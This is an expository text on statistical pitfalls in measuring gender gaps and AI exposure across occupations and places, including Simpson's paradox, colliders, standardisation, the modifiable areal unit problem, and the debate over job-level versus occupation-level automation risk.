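Sex influences occupation through schooling, expectations and hiring, so occupation is a mediator between sex and job loss. Sex can affect job loss directly, if employers treat women and men in the same job differently, or indirectly, through the jobs they hold. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) describes the Berkeley admissions data in these terms, with overall rates reflecting both effects and rates within departments isolating the direct one.

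The right comparison depends on the question:

- Are women treated worse than men in the same job? This calls for the split figures. In the invented company the answer appears to be no, since men lose their jobs more often in both occupations.
- Which group bears more of the job loss? This calls for the combined figures. The answer is women, at 6.8% against 4.4%.

The second question can be answered with a count, so it needs no causal theory. A government deciding how much retraining to offer women would need that count, and knowing that the gap disappears or reverses after controlling for occupation would help little.

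The first question is about what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the natural direct effect. For Berkeley, we would imagine that women applied to the same departments but wrote "male" on the form. For the company, we imagine that women keep their occupations but employers treat them as men. Their rate of job loss would then be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 3% = 8.6%. Their actual rate is 6.8%, so the within-occupation part of the gap is 6.8 − 8.6 = −1.8 points.

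Equal treatment within occupations doesn't make the overall outcome fair. Bickel and colleagues concluded that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that one can still judge the Berkeley outcome unfair because of what shaped the choice of department. An analyst who splits the figures by occupation should tell the reader that they leave out any unfairness in how people came to be in those occupations.

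Researchers who study pay face the same choice. In South Korea, *Does the Gender Wage Gap Originate at Labor Market Entry?* (2026) reports that accounting for industry, region, firm size and public-sector employment shrinks the gap in starting pay by about a third. That third is still a real difference in pay, which comes from the kinds of jobs women enter.

Splitting figures by occupation can reverse the sign of a gap. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) examined which job postings language models would recommend women for. The postings for which Llama-3.1 favoured women offered lower pay overall, but higher pay among postings in the same occupation and state. The gap vanished after further controls, especially for whether the job was full-time, part-time or an internship. The figure without controls is the one needed to tell whether the model steers women toward lower-paid work, since occupation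 and working hours are part of what it steers them toward. The later figures help to explain how the gap arises.

### When an unmeasured cause affects both occupation and job loss

The split figures can be wrong even for the question about equal treatment. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the Berkeley analysis in the 1970s. If an unmeasured factor influences both the department people apply to and their chance of admission, comparing women and men within departments gives a biased answer. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, suggest technical skill as one such factor.

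The invented company shows how serious the bias can be. Suppose 60% of the women and 60% of the men have strong technical skills, but the records don't include skill. Suppose also that the risk of job loss depends only on skill and occupation, not on sex.

| Occupation and skill | Risk of job loss | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks, skilled | 6% | 400 | 0 |
| Clerks, unskilled | 10% | 400 | 200 |
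| Technicians, skilled | 2% | 200 | 600 |
| Technicians, unskilled | 6% | 0 | 200 |

These numbers match the original table. Half of the female clerks are skilled, so 8% of them lose their jobs, compared with 10% of the male clerks, none of whom are skilled. Among technicians, all the women are skilled and 2% lose their jobs, while a quarter of the men are unskilled, which raises the men's rate to 3%. Men seem to be at a disadvantage in both occupations, although the company dismisses equally skilled women and men at the same rate.

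The apparent disadvantage comes from hiring. Every skilled man and half of the unskilled men became technicians, but only a third of the skilled women did. Women in either job are therefore more skilled on average than men in the same job. Unequal treatment in hiring makes women appear to have an advantage later, and in other circumstances it could hide worse treatment of women within a job.

Statisticians call occupation a collider here because both sex and skill affect it. Splitting the figures by a collider links causes that were unrelated. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. If we know that at least one landed tails and then learn that the first landed heads, we can infer that the second landed tails. Likewise, if we learn that a technician in this company is a woman, we can infer that she is skilled. Comparing all women with all men across occupations avoids this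 problem because skill is equally common in both groups.

Measuring skill would solve the problem in the example, but real analysts rarely know whether they have measured everything relevant. Bhadane and colleagues therefore use a formula for the lowest and highest possible direct effects when an unmeasured common cause may exist. In the company example, being a woman could change the risk of job loss by between −75.6 and +24.4 percentage points among clerks, and between −22 and +78 points among technicians. Both ranges include zero, so the job-loss table cannot show whether the company treats women and men in the same job differently. Bhadane and colleagues also tested data from Berkeley's six largest departments and concluded that fairness there is "undecidable" from the available data.

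This is weaker than the conclusion of Bickel and colleagues, who explicitly assumed that women and men applying to the same field were equally qualified. It shows that the reassuring figures depend on that assumption as well as on the admissions records, not that Berkeley discriminated.

### Giving both groups the same mix of occupations

Analysts often want one number for each group that removes the effect of their different jobs. Standardisation provides it by applying the same occupational weights $w_k$ to both groups:

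$$R_g^{\text{std}}=\sum_k w_k\,r_{g,k}$$

With equal weights for clerks and technicians, the company's rate is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 2% = 5.0% for women and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3% = 6.5% for men. The gap changes from 2.4 points against women to 1.5 points against men.

| Weights | Women | Men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own mix | 6.8% | 4.4% | +2.4 |
| Women's mix for both (80% clerks) | 6.8% | 8.6% | −1.8 |
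| Equal mix for both (50% clerks) | 5.0% | 6.5% | −1.5 |
| Men's mix for both (20% clerks) | 3.2% | 4.4% | −1.2 |

The standardised rates describe an imaginary workforce in which half the women and half the men are clerks and the rates within each occupation stay the same. In the actual workforce, 68 women and 44 men lost their jobs. The size of the standardised gap depends on the weights given to the occupations. Its sign could also have depended on them if women had fared better than men in one occupation and worse in the other. Equal weights are a natural choice here because the company employs 1,000 people in each occupation.

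The standardised rates also don't predict what would happen if the company balanced its workforce. In the version with unmeasured skill, assigning half of each sex to each occupation regardless of skill would give women and men the same rate, 5.6%. Standardisation gets this wrong because it assumes that women newly hired as technicians would be as safe as the highly selected women already there.

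Small cells can also dominate a standardised figure. Berkeley's six largest departments admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women who applied. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a worked example from a statistics textbook, weights each department by its total number of applicants and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. Almost all of this four-point gap comes from one department, which admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones. Only 108 women applied there, but their admission rate was weighted by all 933 of the department's applicants.

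A gap of zero can also be misleading. Bickel and colleagues imagine a university in which one department admits 50 too few women and another admits 50 too many. Their summary measure would show no bias, although both departments discriminate.

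## Does the answer change if occupations or places are grouped differently?

The invented company's job-loss table had two rows because an analyst chose to group its jobs into two occupations, clerk and technician. Another analyst might have separated receptionists from invoice clerks, or counted the clerks who run the databases as technicians, and would have found different gaps in the same personnel records. Geographers have the same problem with maps, which they call the modifiable areal unit problem. The results of an analysis depend on the units used to group the data, and those units could have been drawn differently.

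The modifiable areal unit problem has two parts, scale and zoning. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference entry for geographers, explains that scale concerns sets of units that nest inside one another, and zoning concerns sets with the same number of units but different boundaries. Wong's *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (2004) gives American examples of both. Washington, D.C., has 433 census block groups nested inside 188 larger tracts, so moving from one to the other changes the scale. The Census Bureau divides the country into nine divisions and the Environmental Protection Agency into ten regions, so moving between those mostly changes the zoning.

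Grouping occupations raises problems of both scale and zoning. Going from the 867 detailed occupations of the American classification to its 459 broad ones changes the scale. Going from those 459 to the 436 unit groups of the international classification, ISCO-08, changes almost only the zoning, because the number of groups is similar but the boundaries between them differ.

### Fewer units, stronger correlations

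C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl published the first evidence of a scale effect in 1934. They correlated juvenile delinquency with monthly rents across 252 census areas, then merged the areas into fewer and fewer units and recalculated.

| Number of areas | Correlation between delinquency and rent |
|---|---|
| 252 | −0.502 |
| 200 | −0.569 |
| 150 | −0.606 |
| 100 | −0.667 |
| 50 | −0.685 |
| 25 | −0.763 |

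The data on young people and rents stayed the same throughout. In 1950, Udny Yule and Maurice Kendall did something similar with farming data for English counties and got correlations ranging from 0.22 to 0.99.

Robinson's correlations also grew when he merged states into regions. Merging areas tends to strengthen correlations, but it doesn't always. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations, which measure how widely each quantity varies. Merging usually shrinks both the covariance and the standard deviations, and the correlation weakens if the covariance shrinks proportionally more than the product. Reynolds (1998), in *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, points out that a second series of correlations in Gehlke and Biehl's article began at −0.563, weakened, and then strengthened to −0.621.

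Which units get merged also matters. Hubert Blalock showed this in 1964, starting from a correlation of 0.54 between the non-white share of an area's population and the income gap between white and non-white residents. When he merged neighbouring areas until ten units were left, the correlation rose to 0.81. When he merged areas with similar values of either variable, it rose to 0.95. When he merged areas at random, it showed no steady trend and was 0.26 with ten units.

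Occupational classifications group similar kinds of work together, and the kind of work largely determines exposure. Their broad groups are therefore more like Blalock's sorted areas than his random ones, and correlations will probably look stronger across the 23 major groups than across the 867 occupations. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) introduces an index of exposure to robots and compares it with the AI index of Felten, Raj and Seamans. Across 22 job families, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.93, so the families most exposed to robots tend to be the least exposed to AI. The correlation across individual occupations could be much weaker.

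The geographer Robin Flowerdew tested how often a change of scale matters by comparing the correlations among 18 variables from the 2001 census of England at the three standard levels of publication. The correlations differed significantly between levels in about 60% of cases.

### Six zones in Iowa

Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor, who named the problem in 1979, tested how much the choice of boundaries alone could change a correlation. They correlated the Republican share of the vote with the share of residents over 65 across Iowa's 99 counties, then combined the counties into six zones in five different ways.

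| Units | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 99 counties | 0.3466 |
| 6 congressional districts | 0.2651 |
| 6 districts proposed by Republicans | 0.4823 |
| 6 districts proposed by Democrats | 0.6274 |
| 6 functional regions | 0.7128 |
| 6 urban and rural types | 0.8624 |

The link between age and Republican voting is weak when counties are grouped by congressional district but very strong when they are grouped into urban and rural types. Openshaw and Taylor then tried other groupings. Even with 72 zones, a modest reduction from the 99 counties, they found correlations from −0.579 to 0.927.

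An analyst who picks a map without looking at the answer is unlikely to hit one of those extremes. Reynolds gives a better idea of the ordinary risk, using artificial data designed to resemble Iowa's and 1,000 random regroupings at each level. In one of the more volatile cases, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 with 45 zones and from −0.76 to 0.90 with 10. The ten-zone correlations averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If they followed a bell curve, as most of the simulated results roughly did, about one map in five would have shown a negative correlation.

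### Four occupations, three answers

The same thing can happen to a gap between women and men. In an invented example, four occupations have 100 workers each, and women and men in the same occupation are equally exposed.

| Occupation | Share of women | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.2 |
| B | 80% | 0.8 |
| C | 20% | 0.1 |
| D | 10% | 0.7 |

With the four occupations kept separate, women's average exposure is 0.455 and men's is 0.445, so there is almost no gap. If the statistical office publishes only two groups of two occupations each, it can pair the occupations in three ways.

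| Grouping | Women | Men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate occupations | 0.455 | 0.445 | +0.01 |
| A with B, C with D | 0.485 | 0.415 | +0.07 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.420 | 0.480 | −0.06 |
| A with D, B with C | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0 |

All three pairings use two groups of 200 workers, so their results differ only because of how the groups are drawn (zoning). Women look more exposed than men under the first pairing, less exposed under the second and equally exposed under the third.

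At least two of the pairings are easy to defend. For example, A could be childcare, B office administration, C warehouse work and D engineering. An official who separates desk work from hands-on work would pair childcare with warehousing and administration with engineering, and would report that men are more exposed. An official who separates services and administration from industry would pair childcare with administration and warehousing with engineering, and would report that women are more exposed.

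The covariance split from the discussion of ecological inference explains these errors. Merging two occupations discards the covariance between exposure and share of women within the pair, which is zero only if the two occupations have the same exposure or the same share of women. Pairing A with B and C with D discards a gap of −0.06, because women in each pair are slightly more concentrated in the occupation with much lower exposure. Pairing A with C and B with D discards a gap of +0.07, because women are much more concentrated in the occupation with slightly higher exposure. A large gap in the detailed data would still have shown up despite either error, but the actual gap is only 0.01, much smaller than both errors.

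Studies use very different levels of detail, from the 89 British occupational groups that Henseke and colleagues had to use to the 774 American occupations in Sartor and colleagues. If one study finds a small difference between women and men and another does not, the level of detail may be part of the reason.

### Uneven detail in official classifications

Official classifications divide some kinds of work more finely than others. The American one has a separate code for college teachers of each subject, such as history, sociology and geography, but a single code for all customer service representatives, whether they answer calls for a bank or a phone company.

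How finely a classification divides occupations affects any ranking that gives each occupation one line. In the robotics index, 18 of the 20 least exposed occupations are college teachers in different subjects, and the other two are telemarketers and door-to-door sales workers. If the classification had a single code for college teachers, 17 other occupations would move into the bottom 20, and readers would get a quite different impression of which work is least exposed to robots.

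Averages that count every unit equally also depend on how the units are drawn. Wong found that the average non-white share of the population in Washington, D.C. was 72% across tracts and 56% across zip codes, while the citywide share was 69%. Weighting each area by its population would remove the discrepancy. Employment weights do the same for occupations, and they matter most where the classification is most uneven. Statements such as "a third of occupations are highly exposed" are unweighted, so the share changes whenever somebody splits an occupation code.

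Weights can correct the overall average, but they can't correct the gap between women and men in the four-occupation example, because every figure there already uses them.

### Workers who disappear between codes

Classifications also change, and different datasets use different versions. When an old code splits into two new ones, analysts converting scores back to the old version must decide how to combine the two new scores. If the new occupations have exposures of 0.2 and 0.8, and 90% of the workers are in the first, a plain average gives the old code 0.5, while an average weighted by employment gives it 0.26. Analysts who lack the employment figures often have to use the plain average or drop the code.

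Dropping occupation codes can remove an unrepresentative set of workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) had to translate occupation codes to attach some of their AI scores to an American panel of workers, and 65.9% of the records were matched. Women made up 50% of the matched records and 39% of the dropped ones. The average age was 39.6 in the matched records and 41.5 in the dropped ones, and the share with at least a bachelor's degree was 31% and 47%. These figures imply that about 46% of the full panel were women and 36% were graduates. A comparison of graduates with other workers would therefore leave out about 44% of the panel's graduates.

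<br>

The number of missing occupation codes is a poor measure of how much their loss distorts the data. Sartor and colleagues could match 682 of their 774 occupations to the AI index, which uses an older version of the American codes, so they lost 92 occupations, or 12%. The matched data contain only 0.2 million computer and mathematical workers out of about 125 million people, or less than 0.2%, while Yin and Ogut put the group's actual share of US employment at 3.4%. The computer and mathematical family still ranks as the most exposed to AI of the 22 families, but this ranking is based on the few occupations whose codes did not change.

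### Exposure by industry and place

Workers can also be grouped by industry. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports the average exposure of job postings in each sector on the β scale of Eloundou and colleagues.

| Sector | Average exposure of postings |
|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 0.584 |
| Information | 0.545 |
| Manufacturing | 0.454 |
| Construction | 0.397 |
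| Health care and social assistance | 0.350 |
| Retail trade | 0.289 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.239 |

Construction ranks in the middle of the full list of sectors, well above retail, but construction and extraction is the least AI-exposed of the 22 job families in the comparison by Sartor and colleagues. The two sources use different indices, and postings are not the same as jobs, but much of the contrast probably comes from comparing an industry with a group of occupations. A construction company also advertises for estimators, accountants and project managers, so industry data are useful for studying building firms as a whole, but studying bricklayers requires occupation data.

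Figures for places usually require an extra round of averaging. Sartor and colleagues first average the occupation scores within each industry, weighting by national employment, and then average the industry scores within each of 3,217 counties, weighting by local employment. Every bank therefore gets the same score, whether a rural branch or a Manhattan headquarters, and county scores differ only because counties have different mixes of industries.

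A map that colours each county by its score shows land area more than the number of workers. The most extreme scores belong to small rural counties, where a single industry can dominate the few employment records available. The researchers therefore drew a second map with one dot for every 250,000 workers. It shows that 43% of workers are in industries highly exposed to AI and 18% are in industries highly exposed to robots. In New York City, 58% of workers are in industries highly exposed to AI.

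In usage data, the ranking of places depends on how their boundaries are drawn. Anthropic (2025) found that California accounted for 25.3% of American use of Claude, compared with 9.3% for New York and 6.7% for Texas. Relative to working-age population, however, the District of Columbia ranked first, with 3.82 times its expected share of use. California's figure averages San Francisco with the farms of the Central Valley, while the District's covers only an urban core. Commuters may also inflate the District's figure if they use Claude at work there but count as residents of Maryland or Virginia. Because the District is a city that American statistics treat like a state, a table of states can't show whether its usage is unusual for a city.

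The relationship between AI use and income also depends on whether the comparison is between states or countries. Anthropic found a weaker correlation between use and income per head across American states than across countries, but a steeper slope. A state with 1% more output per head had about 1.8% more use relative to its population. The slope can be steeper even when the correlation is weaker, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

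Even a city can be too large a unit for measuring AI exposure. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) maps exposure by neighbourhood between 2018 and 2024. Scores stayed above 0.3 in centres of finance and business services such as Guomao, and stayed low in the outer suburban counties. After 2023, high exposure spread somewhat beyond the core but did not reach the periphery. A single average for Beijing would hide these differences, and might show a city-wide rise that large parts of the city never experienced.

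### Findings that hold up under regrouping

Some results hold up much better than the Iowa correlations. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a survey of European workers and finds that people in more exposed occupations were more likely to use generative AI at work in all 35 countries. The relationship was statistically significant in all but Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo, where few people used AI and the estimates were therefore imprecise.

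The finding also holds with a different exposure index. Among people of the same age, sex and country, adoption was about 9 percentage points higher in occupations rated one standard deviation more exposed by the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Accounting for education, computer use, industry and workplace size reduces this difference to about 4 points. The association is positive in both cases, but its size depends heavily on which workers the analyst compares.

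The broad order of job families is also fairly stable. Weighting occupations by employment changes the robotics scores of individual families, but Sartor and colleagues found that construction, farming, transport and production stay at the top and teaching and office work stay well below. High AI exposure is concentrated in the centres of large cities, whether places are measured as American counties or Beijing neighbourhoods.

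Regrouping occupations or places most often changes the exact rank of an occupation or county, the strength of a correlation, or a small demographic gap. These results therefore deserve much less confidence.

### Remedies and their limits

Wong recommends repeating an analysis with several sets of units and reporting the range of results. For occupations, this could mean publishing a gap for 867, 459, 98 and 23 groups. Those levels nest, so comparing them tests the scale but barely tests the zoning. An official hierarchy for the four invented occupations would contain only one of the three pairings, so its users would never see the other two. Analysts can test the zoning by regrouping occupations on a different principle, such as the qualifications they require. Random regrouping is more thorough, but it creates categories nobody would use, such as roofers with lawyers, so it tends to overstate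 the uncertainty.

Another remedy is to choose units that match how the labour market works. Economists often use commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where most people both live and work. These suit questions such as whether a clerk who loses a job can find another nearby. The equivalent for occupations would be groups of jobs that people move between. But no boundary fits everybody, since a surgeon may look for work across the whole country and a cleaner only along a bus route. Units chosen for good reasons can also give very different answers from smaller ones. In Iowa, the correlation across functional regions was twice the correlation across counties. It helps to fix the units before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the ones that give the most convenient answer.

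Wong notes that some geographers don't consider differences between levels of aggregation a problem, because different processes operate at each level. This argument is persuasive when the question specifies the unit. A state government setting a training budget needs the figure for its state, even if its counties look different. But the argument doesn't help someone who wants to know whether women are more exposed to AI than men, because that question is about people and doesn't specify a unit.

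Individual records are the best remedy for such questions, provided they include each worker's own exposure. Yule and Kendall distinguished modifiable units, such as a patch of farmland, from units that can't be divided or merged, such as a person. A gap calculated from scores for individual jobs doesn't depend on where one occupation ends and another begins. The panel that Yin and Ogut used has 13.1 million yearly records of individuals, but each gets its AI score from one of 553 occupation codes, so the records add no detail about exposure within an occupation. Surveys that ask about tasks do add that detail, but for far fewer people. The latest British wave has 5,784 workers, an average of 65 for each of the 89 occupation groups, which is enough for only a rough comparison of women and men within each group.

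## How much do jobs with the same title differ?

Surveys of workers' own tasks are worth doing only if jobs with the same occupation code differ substantially. Economists first argued about this in the 2010s, over forecasts of how many jobs computers and robots could take over. Automation risk differs from exposure because it concerns the replacement of a whole job, but the forecasters went from tasks to occupations to workers in much the same way as exposure studies do.

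### From 47% to 9%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if computers could do it and 0 if not. According to the paper, they gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, and they labelled only the occupations they were most confident about. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from nine O\*NET ratings, such as the manual dexterity, originality and persuasion an occupation requires, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They counted everybody in an occupation with a probability above 70% as high-risk.

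Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that high-risk occupations often contain many tasks that are hard to automate, and that workers in the same occupation do different tasks. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering invoices while another handles disputes with the tax office. The economists used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks people how often they do particular tasks at work. Based on workers' own tasks, they estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 countries were automatable, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

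The drop from 47% could have had other causes, since the two studies also used different data and methods. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), the same three economists therefore changed only whether their estimate included differences in tasks within occupations. The share of US jobs at risk was 38% without those differences and 9% with them. So about three-quarters of the workers in occupations above the cut-off (at least 29 of the 38 percentage points) must have had jobs that were themselves below it.

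### Why the count can go wrong in both directions

Job-level scores don't always reduce the number of workers counted as high-risk. Suppose a small country has ten bookkeepers and ten warehouse workers, and anyone with a score above 0.7 counts as high-risk.

| Occupation | Scores of the ten jobs | Average | High-risk jobs, from the average | High-risk jobs, from each job's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
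| Bookkeepers | Four at 0.9, six at 0.6 | 0.72 | 10 | 4 |
| Warehouse workers | Five at 0.9, five at 0.4 | 0.65 | 0 | 5 |

Using occupation averages wrongly counts six bookkeepers as high risk and misses five warehouse workers who are. These errors nearly cancel out, so the national total is 10 instead of 9, even though the method misclassifies 11 of the 20 workers.

Using an occupation's average can only overcount its high-risk workers if the average is above the cut-off, and can only undercount them if it is below. The American total fell so far because many people had been wrongly counted as high-risk, as in the bookkeepers example, and far fewer had been missed, as with the five warehouse workers.

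### Was it the statistical model instead?

Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, argued that the forecasts differed mainly because researchers had chosen different statistical models. They thought that differences in tasks between workers in the same occupation, which the debate had focused on, mattered much less.

Researchers asked 35 Austrian experts from industry and machine learning whether technology would take over the characteristic tasks of the country's most common occupations to a significant degree within ten years. Of those who answered, 3% said yes for childcare workers, 50% for pharmacists and 93% for bookkeeping clerks. The researchers then used PIAAC data to predict a risk for each worker.

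These answers can be used to train two types of model. A binary model is trained on yes-or-no labels, as Frey and Osborne's was. To get clear labels, Stephany and Lorenz kept only the 45 occupations on which at least 75% of the experts agreed. A fractional model is trained on the share of experts who said yes, which is 0.5 for pharmacists. *The future of employment revisited* (Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge, 2023), the later journal version, compared several combinations.

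| Model | Tasks used in the prediction | Austrian workers above 70% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, at least 90% of experts agree | Each worker's own | 57% |
| Binary, at least 75% agree | Each worker's own | 45% |
| Binary, at least 50% agree | Each worker's own | 24% |
| Fractional | The occupation's median | 20% |
| Fractional | Each worker's own | 12% |

Switching from the main binary model to the fractional one lowers the figure from 45% to 12%, a drop of 33 percentage points. Using each worker's own tasks instead of the occupation's median tasks lowers it from 20% to 12%, a drop of 8 points. Based on these numbers, the choice of model matters about four times as much as the task data, although Lorenz and colleagues softened the original claim and named both as causes.

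Much of the 33 points, however, comes from leaving out occupations the experts disagreed on. A model trained only on clear cases, such as childcare and bookkeeping, tends to predict that other jobs are clear cases too, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. When the binary model is also trained on the disputed occupations, its figure drops to 24%, 12 points above the fractional model's. Frey and Osborne labeled only the occupations they felt sure about, which may have raised their figure in the same way.

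The table also has no binary model with occupation-level tasks, so it can't show how much workers' own tasks matter when most scores are near the extremes. The American fall from 38% to 9% cannot be due to a change of model, because Arntz and colleagues changed only the tasks, but the choice of model may still have affected its size.

It is unclear which model gives the better count. In the 2021 preprint, the researchers judged that the binary model fitted better, but in 2023 they preferred the fractional one. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with data held back for testing, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the binary model. But a correlation mostly tests whether a model ranks jobs correctly, and both models ranked broad occupational groups about the same. It doesn't test whether the right number of workers exceed 70%. The fractional model pulls scores toward the middle, so few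 exceed a high cut-off, whether or not that is correct.

A more basic weakness of both models is that the experts rated occupations, not individual jobs. The models learn, for example, that occupations whose workers often write reports tend to be low-risk, and then assign a lower risk to any clerk who writes reports. This is ecological inference again, and a pattern across occupations may not hold among clerks. The scores also depend on more than tasks. In the binary model, a private-sector worker with a predicted risk of 80% would have a predicted risk of about 37% in the public sector, with the same tasks and personal characteristics.

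Other job-level studies also produced low figures. *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) repeated the exercise with a finer classification of occupations, and Lorenz and colleagues report its US result as 10%. Konstantinos Pouliakas found 14% for the European Union using a different survey. These studies make a good case that occupation-level forecasts exaggerated the number of high-risk jobs. Their agreement is only weak evidence for any particular number, because they build on the same expert assessments, which Frey and Osborne collected in 2013.

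### Scoring individual jobs for generative AI

The British index of Henseke and colleagues avoids one of these problems because it is built from scores for tasks rather than labels for whole occupations. The researchers divided British jobs into 25 broad occupational groups and had nine language models rate the survey's 44 tasks in each group, for a total of 1,100 combinations. The models assessed whether generative AI could cut the time a task takes by at least 25%, half the saving that Eloundou and colleagues required. The models gave a probability for each level of exposure instead of choosing one, because a general task such as solving problems can include some parts that AI could speed up and others that it couldn't.

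Write $p_{o,k}$ for the exposure of task $k$ in broad occupational group $o$, and $I_{i,k}$ for the importance that worker $i$ gives the task, from 0 for not at all important to 1 for essential. The worker's score is

$$G_i=\frac{\sum_k p_{o,k}\,I_{i,k}}{\sum_k I_{i,k}}$$

Suppose two estate agents have only three possible tasks: writing documents (exposure 0.7), dealing with clients (0.3) and physical work (0). The first agent rates the importance of writing as essential (1), clients as 0.5 and physical work as 0, and scores (0.7 + 0.15) / 1.5 = 0.57. The second leaves the writing to others (0), rates clients as essential and physical work as 0.5, and scores 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. The formula divides by total importance so that nobody gets a higher score just for calling everything essential.

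The nine models' rankings of jobs were much more consistent than their scores, so Henseke and colleagues use each job's percentile rank. The models rate reading and writing long documents among the most exposed tasks, and every model puts physical strength and stamina at the bottom. Two people with the same title will therefore differ most in exposure if one does much more paperwork and the other much more physical work.

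PIAAC data give a rough idea of how large these differences are. Henseke and colleagues applied the same procedure to 84,560 workers in 22 countries, grouped into 35 combinations of broad occupation and industry. These combinations, together with country, sex, age, education and test scores, explain 78% of the variation in exposure rank. The remaining 22% is variation among people who match on all these measures. More detailed occupation codes would probably explain some of it, so 22% is not an estimate for people with the same job title. The result still suggests that occupation captures most of the variation this kind of index can detect.

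The index also predicts who uses AI. Among workers in the same major occupational group, those at the 75th percentile of exposure were about 23 percentage points more likely to report using AI software than those at the 25th. The difference was 15 points after accounting for use of other digital tools. Major groups are very broad, so much of this difference could still come from differences between occupations.

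### Why exposure rose between 2017 and 2024

The average British worker's exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between the 2017 survey and the 2023–24 one. Henseke and colleagues attribute 99.6% of the rise to people working in different occupations and the rest to changes in the tasks of each occupation. Occupations that were highly exposed in 2017 tended to increase their share of employment, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The average exposure of each occupation hardly changed, and the estimated change within occupations is zero, give or take about 0.7 percentile points.

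The 99.6% figure describes a change in averages, so it does not mean that jobs with the same title are 99.6% alike. If half the workers in an occupation had moved toward more exposed tasks and the other half had moved equally far toward less exposed ones, the change within that occupation would also have been zero.

Timing also matters, because the last interviews took place in the first half of 2024, about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT, which gave employers little time to reorganise jobs around it. The researchers also applied the same task scores to both surveys, so measured exposure within an occupation could rise only if the tasks that workers called important changed, not if AI improved.

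### What the British index may miss

A task's exposure score varies only between the 25 broad groups. Solicitors and journalists are in the same group, so writing a long document gets the same score for both. Two solicitors can get different overall scores only by rating the importance of their tasks differently. If one drafts standard contracts for house sales and the other writes new arguments for difficult appeals, AI may help one of them far more, but the index doesn't measure that difference.

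Henseke and colleagues estimate that the 44 tasks also cover only about a third of working hours, based on how people's hours varied with the number of important tasks they reported. Coverage ranges from 17% for machine operatives to 46% for sales and customer service workers. The index treats the rest of the working week as if it were like the part the survey covers.

To test that assumption, the researchers checked how well different versions of the index distinguish workers who report using AI from those who don't. If we pick one worker of each kind at random, the standard index gives the AI user the higher score 72% of the time. This falls to 66% if all the missing hours count as unexposed, and to 52%, close to chance, if they all count as fully exposed. The missing hours are therefore probably a mix of exposed and unexposed work, but we can't tell from this whether two people with the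 same title spend those hours in the same way.

The broad task scores and the missing hours could both make the index understate differences within occupations. Inconsistent answers could make it overstate them, because two people with identical jobs may disagree about what is essential. Each worker answers only once, so the survey can't separate real differences between jobs from differences in how people respond.

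### Weighting tasks by time

An occupation's score also depends on how much each task counts. Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by working time instead of doubling the weight of core tasks, and Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, show how to estimate such weights from O\*NET's surveys. They convert workers' answers about how often they do each task into yearly counts, such as 260 for a daily task, 780 for one done several times a day and 2,080 for one done hourly or more. Workers who never do the task count as zero. If $\mu_{k,i}$ is the average yearly count for task $i$ in occupation $k$, the weight of the task is

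$$w_{k,i}=\frac{\mu_{k,i}}{\sum_j \mu_{k,j}}$$

The clerks in the invented town had a score of 0.6 when core tasks counted double. Suppose they are split between two offices that differ in how often clerks do each of the same three tasks.

| Task | Task score | Times a year, office A | Weight, office A | Times a year, office B | Weight, office B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' e-mails | 1 | 2,080 | 0.67 | 260 | 0.08 |
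| Look up orders | 0.5 | 780 | 0.25 | 780 | 0.25 |
| Hand over parcels | 0 | 260 | 0.08 | 2,080 | 0.67 |
| Clerks' score | | | 0.79 | | 0.21 |

If the offices employ equal numbers of clerks, the weights for the whole occupation give a score of 0.5, which is a better average but still far from the correct score for either office.

Work is also spread unevenly across tasks in real occupations. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the three most frequent tasks take up about 31% of the work in an average occupation, and the top five about 46%. Their weights correlate at only 0.31 to 0.38 with the core-task weights, depending on the type of correlation, and at 0.47 to 0.56 with weights based on how important workers consider each task. Changing the weights can therefore move an occupation up or down an exposure ranking even if the task scores stay the same.

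Weighting tasks by pay instead of by amount of work also changes national totals. Tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software make up 42% of work in the occupations studied, but 51% of the wage bill. Unexposed tasks make up 43% of work and 34% of the wage bill. If tasks that need additional software count as half exposed, average exposure is about 0.36 when weighted by work and 0.41 when weighted by pay. These calculations divide each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to their frequency, so they don't show what employers would pay for any single task.

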